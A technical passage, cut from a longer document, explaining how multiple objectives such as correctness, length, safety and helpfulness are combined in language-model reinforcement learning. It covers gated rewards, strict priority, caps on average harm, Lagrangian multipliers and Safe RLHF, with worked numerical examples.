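Σ E[2 × arcsin(√pᵢ(x))]

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that a response to prompt x meets objective i. The combined objective averages over responses before combining the probabilities, so in general no fixed whole-response reward can reproduce its ranking of policies. It also doesn't depend on how often a single response meets both objectives. Suppose one policy's responses are both correct and short half the time and neither otherwise, while another's are only correct half the time and only short the other half. The two policies get the same score.

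A gate can reward the combination directly. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, a response earned the length point only if it was correct. The table gives percentages on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
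|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Plain sum, ordinary GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Plain sum, separate normalisation | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Gate, ordinary GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Gate, separate normalisation | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With separate normalisation, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points but also produced more overlong answers. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +1.9 points.

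Changing the weights worked less well. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely affected the share of overlong AIME answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

A gate can keep training from favouring short answers that are less often correct. Suppose a model solves 55% of problems with long answers and 30% with short ones, and the length point has weight w. Under the plain sum, long answers average 0.55 and short ones 0.30 + w, so training favours short answers when w is above 0.25. With the gate, short answers average 0.30 × (1 + w), so training favours long answers for any weight up to 0.83.

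Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with one reward for passing tests, a gated reward for length and a third for running without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, the models trained with each method passed 65.6% of tests, but separate normalisation led to fewer overlong answers (15.8% rather than 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% rather than 3.9%). Other researchers have since adopted separate normalisation for a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and for turning music into programs in *Decomposer* (2026).

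## Strict priority of one objective over another

With weighted scores, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Suppose Alice wants to rule that out, so she compares policies on safety first and considers helpfulness only when they tie. Economists call this a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only for words that share the first.

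An obvious approximation is to multiply the safety score R₁ by a large number M and add the helpfulness score R₂:

R(x, y) = M × R₁(x, y) + R₂(x, y)

With a suitable M, this score can rank single responses as Alice does, but it can't rank all policies as she does. The policy it ranks first is still sometimes Alice's first choice.

### Ranking responses

Each prompt has finitely many possible responses. Let d be the smallest difference in safety between two responses that don't tie, and let D be the largest difference in helpfulness. The score reproduces Alice's ranking if:

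M > D / d

A safer response then gains at least M × d, which is more than it can lose on helpfulness. If two responses tie on safety, the more helpful one gets the higher reward. With safety scores of 0 or 1 and helpfulness scores from 0 to 10, any M above 10 is large enough.

A reward can be called "lexicographic" and still fail this test. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets and none for secondary criteria. Any other idea earns one point for each criterion it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. Giving 5 points for each primary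 criterion and 1 for each secondary one would respect the priority.

When a reward model produces the safety scores, exact ties are rare, so helpfulness would almost never count. Two responses might score 7.312 and 7.311, and M would have to exceed 10,000 to rank them strictly by safety. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) does this to infer people's priorities from their choices. In its model, the second objective usually decides when the difference on the first is below a tolerance, which the algorithm learns from the data.

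As a rule for ranking responses, however, a tolerance can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ignores safety differences of less than 0.5:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 9 |
| B | 7.4 | 6 |
| C | 7.8 | 3 |

Suppose safety takes priority over helpfulness, and helpfulness decides only when two responses have close enough safety scores to count as tied. Response A can then beat B, and B can beat C, on helpfulness, while C beats A on safety. These preferences form a cycle, so no scalar score can match them, whatever the scorer reads. Rounding the safety scores to whole numbers first, and counting only equal scores as ties, avoids the problem because two responses that tie with a third then also tie with each other.

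### Ranking policies

A policy's average safety can take any value in a range, so there is no smallest difference d. Suppose a safe response scores 1 for safety and a violation scores 0, and let M be 1,000. One policy never violates and averages 0.5 on helpfulness, while another violates once in 10,000 responses and averages 0.7. Their expected scores are:

1,000 × 1 + 0.5 = 1,000.5

1,000 × 0.9999 + 0.7 = 1,000.6

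The second policy scores higher, although Alice prefers the first. Raising M to 10,000 corrects this comparison, but a policy that commits a violation once in 100,000 responses and averages 0.7 in helpfulness then scores higher than the safe one. For any M, an advantage of 0.2 in helpfulness outweighs every violation rate below 0.2/M.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that no single reward can reproduce a strict priority between two objectives, unless one objective gives every policy the same value or the two rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order.

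A function that gives each policy one real number cannot represent strict priority for safety either, as Subramani and colleagues' result on functions of policies implies. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic argument in 1954. Every level of safety would need its own interval of numbers, and there are more levels of safety than there can be separate intervals.

The obstacle is keeping the policies in order. There are enough real numbers to give each policy its own because, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a square contains as many points as a line. Alice could alternate the digits of a policy's two averages, so that a safety of 0.71 and a helpfulness of 0.34 become 0.7314. But a safety of 0.72 and a helpfulness of 0.14 become 0.7124, which is lower even though that policy is safer.

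### Finding the best policy

A score that misranks some policies may still rank the right one first. M > D/d guarantees this if a policy can give each response to each prompt any probability. Average safety is highest only when every response the policy gives has the top safety score for its prompt. Among such policies, average helpfulness is highest when every response is the most helpful of the safest ones for its prompt. These are exactly the responses with the highest M × R₁ + R₂.

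A real model can't adjust every response separately, so reducing violations may also make it less helpful. Suppose the best helpfulness it can achieve with violation rate v is 0.5 + √v. Training then maximises:

M × (1 − v) + 0.5 + √v

The derivative with respect to v is 1/(2√v) − M, which is zero when v = 1/(4M²). The optimal violation rate falls quickly as M rises, but it never reaches zero:

| M | Optimal violation rate | Violations in a billion responses |
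|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 2,500,000 |
| 100 | 0.0025% | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000025% | 250 |

This happens because √v has infinite slope at v = 0, so for any fixed penalty M, a small enough v adds more helpfulness than the penalty subtracts. If helpfulness were 0.5 + 20v instead, any M above 20 would make zero violations optimal.

Such steep trade-offs can arise when a model has to judge which requests are harmful. Suppose its suspicion scores follow a bell curve for harmless requests and an equally wide one, centred two standard deviations higher, for harmful requests. The model answers any request that scores below a cut-off. If it answers 50% of harmless requests, it also answers 2.3% of harmful ones. If it lowers the cut-off until it answers 16% of harmless requests, it answers 0.13% of harmful ones, and if it answers only 2.3% of harmless requests, it answers 0.003% of harmful ones.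 As the cut-off falls, the helpfulness lost per violation avoided grows without limit. Lowering the cut-off always prevents some violations, however, so the best policy under strict priority is to refuse everything.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also keeps the optimal model's violation rate above zero, because it leaves every banned response with some probability.

### Does it help that computers are finite?

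A computer stores each of a model's parameters with limited precision, so a given network can represent only finitely many policies. There is therefore a smallest nonzero difference in average safety between policies, and some enormous M does rank them all as Alice would.

But this M is of little use. Two different networks almost never have exactly the same violation rate, so a correct lexicographic ranking would almost never depend on helpfulness.

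Developers also have to estimate violation rates from samples. A policy that averages one violation in 10,000 responses will produce none in a sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time, and M has no effect on a violation that doesn't appear. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 responses without a violation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety test after training, based on an upper confidence bound on the average cost. The guarantee holds with high probability but not certainty.

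When violations do appear, the penalty makes differences in helpfulness hard to detect. At M = 1,000 and a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 10 per response. The trainer needs about 10,000 responses to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1, which is half the difference in helpfulness between the two policies above. If M is ten times larger, the trainer needs a hundred times as many responses to reach the same standard error.

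In GRPO, increasing the penalty M eventually stops strengthening the training signal against violations. Suppose one response in a group of eight is a violation. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that response's multiplier is about −2.65 and the others' are about +0.38, whether M is a thousand or a million. At M = 1,000, a point of helpfulness changes a safe response's multiplier by only 0.003.

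### Keeping the scores separate

Strict priority breaks only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that Alice's preferences satisfy the other three if and only if she can give each response a list of numbers, average the lists position by position, and compare the resulting lists lexicographically. Her objective can therefore still be an average, but of lists rather than single numbers.

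Alice can add any multiple of the safety score to the helpfulness score without changing her ranking of policies. Helpfulness matters only between policies that tie on safety, and those all receive the same addition. Adding helpfulness to the safety score, however, would change the ranking.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's theorem and treats finite lists as a special case. With finitely many responses, a finite list is always enough, but the theorem doesn't determine how long it must be. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two numbers suffice. They assume that one outcome, o†, is so unsafe that any chance of it is unacceptable. Their Safety First axiom says that for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every probability ε above zero:

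ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". If Alice's preferences among safe outcomes are continuous, each safe outcome gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The policy with no violations then averages (0, 0.5). The other policy averages (−0.0001, 0.7) if violations count as zero for helpfulness, and it ranks lower because the first numbers are compared first.

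*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) proves a mirror-image theorem about infinitely good outcomes, such as salvation in Pascal's wager. It also shows that one number is enough if it can be infinite. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with quantities larger than every whole number. If M is one of these infinite quantities, M × R₁ + R₂ ranks policies exactly as Alice does. But storing such a number on a computer amounts to storing the two scores separately.

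Shakerinava and colleagues extend their result to agents that act over many steps. If an agent earns 5 points and then has a 10% chance of causing the unsafe outcome, the 5 points add only 4.5 to its average, because an unsafe ending cancels everything earned earlier. Scoring single steps in this way requires another axiom, memorylessness, under which past events don't affect preferences about the future. Scoring the whole response doesn't require this axiom, because Hausner's theorem applies directly to complete responses.

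With discounting, some policy in this framework is optimal from every starting state and never needs to choose at random, as with ordinary rewards. For text with a maximum length, working backwards from the last token gives the same result without discounting. Neither property is guaranteed when the goal includes a cap on average violations.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice. Safety First is a demanding axiom because it requires Alice to prefer a model that refuses every request to a very useful one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation. The researchers propose no new training method, and they note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a particular task in a known, fixed environment.

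### Training with a strict priority

Since no fixed M is always enough, some methods adjust the weight during training. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance τ of the best level reached so far, k₁. In effect, the trainer maximises:

λ × J₁(π) + J₂(π)

J₁ and J₂ are the policy's averages on the two objectives. The trainer raises the weight λ whenever J₁ falls below k₁ − τ and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. The tolerance τ shrinks as training continues. In the √v example, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a weight of 50, and a rate of 1 in a million requires 500. Skalse and colleagues prove that their methods converge to lexicographically optimal policies under certain conditions, but the methods don't guarantee safe behaviour during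 training.

They also propose algorithms that, in each state, keep only the actions within τ of the best value on the first objective, then choose among them using the second. The convergence proof requires τ to be smaller than every difference between two actions' true values, but developers usually can't know those differences in advance.

A threshold makes the priority less extreme. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study goals such as arriving within 30 minutes and then minimising the cost, where arriving sooner has no extra value. A 1998 adaptation of Q-learning handles such goals badly and sometimes never reaches the destination. Tercan and Prabhu trace much of the trouble to the values it is meant to learn, which depend on more than the current state. Whether an agent has time to take a slow, cheap road depends on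 how much time it has already used.

They instead improve the most important objective that is still below its threshold, after removing any part of the update that would harm a more important one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also project updates this way in *LPPG-RL*, and criticise earlier methods for relying on hand-tuned thresholds or working only in discrete domains.

### Strict priorities for language models

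Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *SPA* that fully optimising harmlessness before helpfulness is infeasible for language models, because the classical guarantees assume much simpler optimisation problems. They have a model score its own responses, then build training pairs in which the preferred response is either more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful. The model then trains on these pairs with a single preference loss.

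This respects the priority when choosing the preferred response, but not when weighting each pair. The weight depends on the difference in total score, so a pair has no influence if its preferred response is one point safer and one point less helpful.

On one safety benchmark, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmlessness score from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. A variant that used Direct Preference Optimization reached 9.96 and 5.80. Strict priority for harmlessness ranks the variant higher, although it is only 0.06 points more harmless and is 1.34 points less helpful. Few developers would make that trade, and under the researchers' own definition of priority, safety only has to reach a threshold.

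*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, October 2026) applied priorities to a 30-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems, using specialist models trained beforehand as teachers. A wrong answer goes to the correctness teacher. A correct answer with below-average reasoning goes to the reasoning teacher, and a correct, well-reasoned answer goes to the conciseness teacher only if it scores below average for conciseness. If an answer passes every check, training leaves the model's behaviour on it essentially unchanged. The method also removes any part of a teacher's correction that opposes a higher-priority teacher.

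The table shows the percentage of the best specialist's improvement that each method kept. The starting model is at 0 and the best specialist at 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458 | −154 | 356 |
| Weighted sum, 25 times the weight on correctness | −32 | −2 | 91 |
| Other rewards count only if the answer is correct | 70 | 40 | 49 |
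| Priority-based teaching | 103 | 103 | 47 |

With equal weights, the average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. With a weight of 25 on correctness, accuracy was still only 70.0%. At ordinary group sizes, that weight is large enough to give every correct answer in a group more credit than every wrong one. But when all the answers in a group are correct, only the other rewards distinguish them, and training then favours shorter reasoning. This may reduce accuracy on other problems, which would explain why the policy's average accuracy fell even though correct answers got more credit than wrong ones.

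The advantage over the correctness gate is less certain than the percentages suggest. The best specialist was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the starting model, so keeping 103% of the gain instead of 70% amounts to about one point. The methods also differ in more than their priorities, because only one uses teachers. A fairer test used the same teachers and compared assigning them to answers by priority with assigning them at random, without filtering out opposing corrections in either case. Assignment by priority kept 95% of the accuracy gain, while random assignment kept 30%.

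With four teachers and five objectives, the full method kept 91% of the accuracy gain, but two lower-priority objectives scored slightly below the starting model. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy. They warn that strict assignment can leave the later teachers with too small a role, because a model that keeps getting hard problems wrong is never trained to answer them concisely.

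## Limits on how often a model may do something

When a model can't separate harmful requests perfectly from harmless ones, strict priority for safety may lead it to refuse everything. Alice might instead accept some harm as long as it is rare. She then wants the most helpful policy whose average harm is no higher than a cap, c:

maximise E[help(x, y)] subject to E[harm(x, y)] ≤ c

If a harmful response counts as 1 and any other response as 0, a cap of c = 0.1 allows an average of up to one harmful response in ten. This is an expectation constraint, and researchers call a task with such caps a constrained Markov decision process. The cap limits how often the model gives harmful responses but doesn't rule out any particular response. A ban is stricter because it requires every response the model can give to be harmless.

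### A risk worth taking one time in ten

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The safe one has help 0 and harm 0, and the risky one has help 1 and harm 1. A policy that gives the risky response with probability p averages p on both measures, so with c = 0.1 the best policy gives the risky response 10% of the time.

A developer might try to produce this policy with the score help − λ × harm, where λ is a fixed price on harm. The expected score is:

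p − λ × p = (1 − λ) × p

If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risk, and if λ is above 1, it never does. At λ = 1 every policy scores 0, so the right policy ties with all the others. No other choice of scores helps, for the same reason that no score can make flipping a fair coin the single best policy.

The problem is milder when there are many prompts. Take ten equally common prompts, each with a safe response that has no help or harm and a risky one with harm 1. The risky responses have help 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Under a cap of 0.1 on average harm, the best policy gives the risky response only on the last prompt, and any λ between 0.9 and 1 produces that policy. Under a cap of 0.15, the best policy also gives the risky response half the time on the prompt where its help is 0.9, and no fixed λ makes that policy the only optimal one.

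Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, cites the general result that with n caps, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A language model under one cap therefore needs to randomise after at most one prefix, however many prompts it answers. But the developer still has to find λ, which depends on both the prompts and the cap.

### How a cap reverses preferences

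A cap also breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing two policies with the same third policy can't change their order. Consider three policies and a cap of 0.10:

| Policy | Average harm | Average help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 |

Alice prefers A to B because both meet the cap and A is more helpful. Her preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with C. The mix of A and C has an average harm of 0.125, which breaks the cap, while the mix of B and C has 0.075, so she prefers the mix with B.

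Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that caps also violate continuity. Alice ranks B between A and C, so continuity requires some mix of A and C to be as good as B. But any chance of C raises the harm above 0.10 and makes the mix worse than B.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* considers a full ranking of policies in which those within the cap rank above those over it. Policies within the cap are ranked by helpfulness, and those over it by harm. The paper proves that no single reward can reproduce this ranking unless ranking policies by helpfulness gives the same order as ranking them by safety, or the cap makes no difference.

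When a cap on harm is a rough guide, it is plausible that few people see a great difference between harm rates of 9.9% and 10.1%, so a fixed penalty for harm may describe what they want better than the cap does. This is less plausible when a contract imposes the cap and exceeding it has consequences. Even then, the consequences usually depend on how many responses in a batch fail, and a score for the whole batch could reflect that number.

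### Szepesvári's case against merging the rewards

Szepesvári uses constrained tasks to test the reward hypothesis, and warns against what he calls the "scalarization fallacy". Under standard conditions there is an optimal penalty on harm, λ*. If we build that penalty into the reward, the resulting ordinary problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but such a policy may be wrong for the constrained problem. In the two-response example λ* is 1, and with that penalty every policy scores the same.

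He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still randomise evenly, because Bob could exploit any other strategy if he changed his own. Similarly, the right policy is the one that remains a good choice when the penalty for harm can change.

Caps also link unrelated prompts. Suppose half of all users send the prompt with the risky response and the other half ask for something that can't cause harm. The model can then give the risky response to 20% of the first group's prompts and still average 0.1. If that group grows to 80% of users, the model can give it to only 12.5% of their prompts. A model trained for the first mix would exceed the cap with the second. In an ordinary problem, however, one policy is best whatever the mix of starting states.

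Szepesvári notes that randomising also raises questions about accountability and reproducibility for developers when chance decides what a customer sees. Yet ruling it out makes the general problem much harder. Linear programming can find the best randomised policy, whereas even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the caps is NP-hard.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for tasks with caps. He still recommends research on single rewards, because gradient-based training can solve constrained tasks if it keeps adjusting how it combines the rewards. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of goals that includes caps, and shows that no fixed reward can express them. That result does not apply to a reward that changes during training.

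### Adjusting the price of harm during training

In Lagrangian training, the trainer looks for the policy that maximises:

J_help(π) − λ × (J_harm(π) − c)

J_help and J_harm are the policy's averages. The trainer also measures the average harm as training proceeds and updates λ, called the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_harm(π) − c))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The penalty on harm rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls while it is below. At any moment each response gets a single number, help − λ × harm, but λ depends on how the policy has behaved, so no fixed R(x, y) describes the whole process.

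The theory of duality explains why this can work. It requires a policy that meets the cap with room to spare, known as Slater's condition. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) considers this reasonable in practice, because a model that refuses harmful questions is safe, if less helpful. Some λ* then exists at which the best value of the penalised objective equals the best helpfulness possible under the cap. In the two-response example, the best penalised value for a given λ is:

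0.1 × λ + max(0, 1 − λ)

This is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.1, the helpfulness of the right policy. Duality therefore gives the right value, but the policy may still be wrong.

Suppose η is 0.5, λ starts at 0.98, and the trainer finds the best policy in each round. In the first round the policy always takes the risk. Its harm is 0.9 above the cap, so λ rises by 0.45 to 1.43. The policy then never takes the risk, so its harm is 0.1 below the cap and λ falls by 0.05 a round. After nine such rounds λ is back at 0.98 and the cycle repeats. The policy takes the risk in one round out of ten, which is exactly the right average, but no single round produces the right policy.

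Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent keeps acting while the updates continue, its long-run behaviour meets the caps with probability 1, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times η. But the developer can't stop at some round and expect the policy from that round to be close to optimal. They therefore make λ an input to the policy and keep updating λ after deployment. For a language model, this would require measuring harm reliably in use. A developer could instead save the policies from a full cycle and pick one at random for each conversation.

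Oscillation also depends on the relative speed of the two updates. In Szepesvári's simulation of a task with one state and two actions, the policy settled when λ changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between its extremes when the policy changed faster. He observed in 2020 that nearly all papers with two speeds had the policy change faster.

### What the penalty for drifting changes

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, each λ has exactly one best policy. Suppose the starting model takes the risk half the time and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1. The best policy's odds of taking the risk are then e^((1 − λ)/0.1), so with λ = 1.22 it takes the risk 10% of the time. A fixed score therefore singles out the right policy here, but the λ it needs depends on the starting model. If the starting model takes the risk 90% of the time, λ must be 1.44 to reach the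 same 10%.

Some methods therefore calculate λ first and use it throughout training. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) call these one-shot methods and object that the calculation assumes the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly, which a real network may be unable to do. Small errors in λ also matter, since using 1.1 instead of 1.22 in the first example would raise the risk from 10% to 27%.

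### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined Lagrangian training with human feedback for language models. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned to score helpfulness, and another learned a cost meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

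The researchers first stated their goal as a ban on any response with a cost above 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they capped the average cost instead. The cap was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

This cap on average cost doesn't directly limit the share of harmful responses. Costs can be negative, so very harmless responses offset harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of 0, the same as ten borderline responses with a cost of 0.

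The trainer updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

new log λ = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − cap)

Here α is the step size. Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca in three rounds. They collected new preference data in each round and, after the first, added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

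The fall doesn't show how much the moving multiplier contributed, because the data changed too. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective but worsened the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, still gave smaller improvements than the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. When training includes a penalty for drifting, there is no theoretical reason for a well-chosen fixed weight to lead to a worse optimum. Training with the moving multiplier may have reached a better weight than the seven tested, or taken a better route to the optimum.

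Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its cap.

### Newer methods for language models

Li, Ju and Shroff address the oscillation by basing the updates on a prediction of the next change. In their experiments, the trainer replaces the latest measurement of excess harm with twice that measurement minus the previous one. If excess harm has just fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, the trainer uses 0.2, as though the fall had continued, so λ rises less and is less likely to overshoot.

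With this kind of update, the last policy provably converges to the right one if the trainer can set every response's probability exactly. For neural networks, it provably converges to somewhere near the right one, under further assumptions. In a test with two responses and a 30% cap on the risky one, ordinary Lagrangian training kept oscillating, while the new method settled at 30%.

They also trained Alpaca on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The new method scored better than ordinary Lagrangian training on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that make ordinary training unstable, so the advantage may be smaller with well-tuned step sizes.

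Other recent work trains without fitted reward models or applies the cap during generation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* alternates between training directly on preference pairs and updating λ, and proves bounds on lost helpfulness and excess harm. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also avoids fitted reward models. It treats use of the model as an interaction with no fixed end, and proves that its algorithms converge to the global optimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) imposes thresholds while the model generates a response, but notes that finding the best multiplier at that stage takes a lot of computation.

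A cap on the final policy still allows harm during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the caps, including altered versions run only to collect feedback. It proves that its method achieves this with high probability. The cycle in the two-response example would fail this requirement because in one round out of ten, the policy takes the risk every time.

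### Banning every harmful response

If harm can't be negative, capping its average at zero is the same as banning it, because the average is zero only when no response is harmful. But then no policy can keep the average strictly below the cap, so Slater's condition fails and a finite λ* may not exist.

A zero cap leads to the same choice as strict priority when a harmless policy is possible. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a map that contains an unsafe region. Under a zero cap or strict priority, the agent goes around the region, while a penalty or a looser cap can lead it to cut across the edge. If every route were unsafe, the agent would still take the least risky one under strict priority, but no route would satisfy the zero cap.

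Developers can enforce a ban by adding a large penalty in training or by removing options when the model generates text. If each harmful response incurs a penalty of M, helpfulness lies between 0 and 1, and refusing everything scores 0, then any policy that scores at least as well as refusing everything gives harmful responses at most 1/M of the time. For M = 1,000, that is 0.1%. This guarantee covers only the average over the training prompts, and only harm that the scorer detects.

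Training alone can't bring the rate to zero because, as Li, Ju and Shroff note, the softmax formula that turns a network's outputs into token probabilities makes every probability positive. An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because every policy with such probabilities would have an expected score of minus infinity, and so they would all tie. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies an infinite penalty once an agent has used up its allowance of harm. The paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the total violation.

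Software can instead remove options, either by setting the probability of a forbidden token to zero or by checking the finished response and drawing another if it breaks the rule. No response that the filter recognises as forbidden then reaches a user, whatever the prompt or training. This guarantee is complete for a rule that a program can check exactly, such as never printing a certain password. For harm in general, the filter depends on a classifier. If 2% of a model's responses are harmful and the classifier misses 1% of those, about 0.02% of the responses that users see are still harmful, and users who look for harmful responses that the classifier misses will find more.

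Blocking tokens and redrawing whole responses can also lead to different behaviour under the same ban. Suppose a model begins with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" otherwise, and that 90% of the "Sure" responses and none of the "Sorry" ones go on to something forbidden. If the software blocks the forbidden continuation, half of all responses still begin with "Sure", compared with about 9% if it redraws whole responses. When the reward only subtracts M for forbidden responses, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model approaches the result of redrawing as M grows, but never reaches it.
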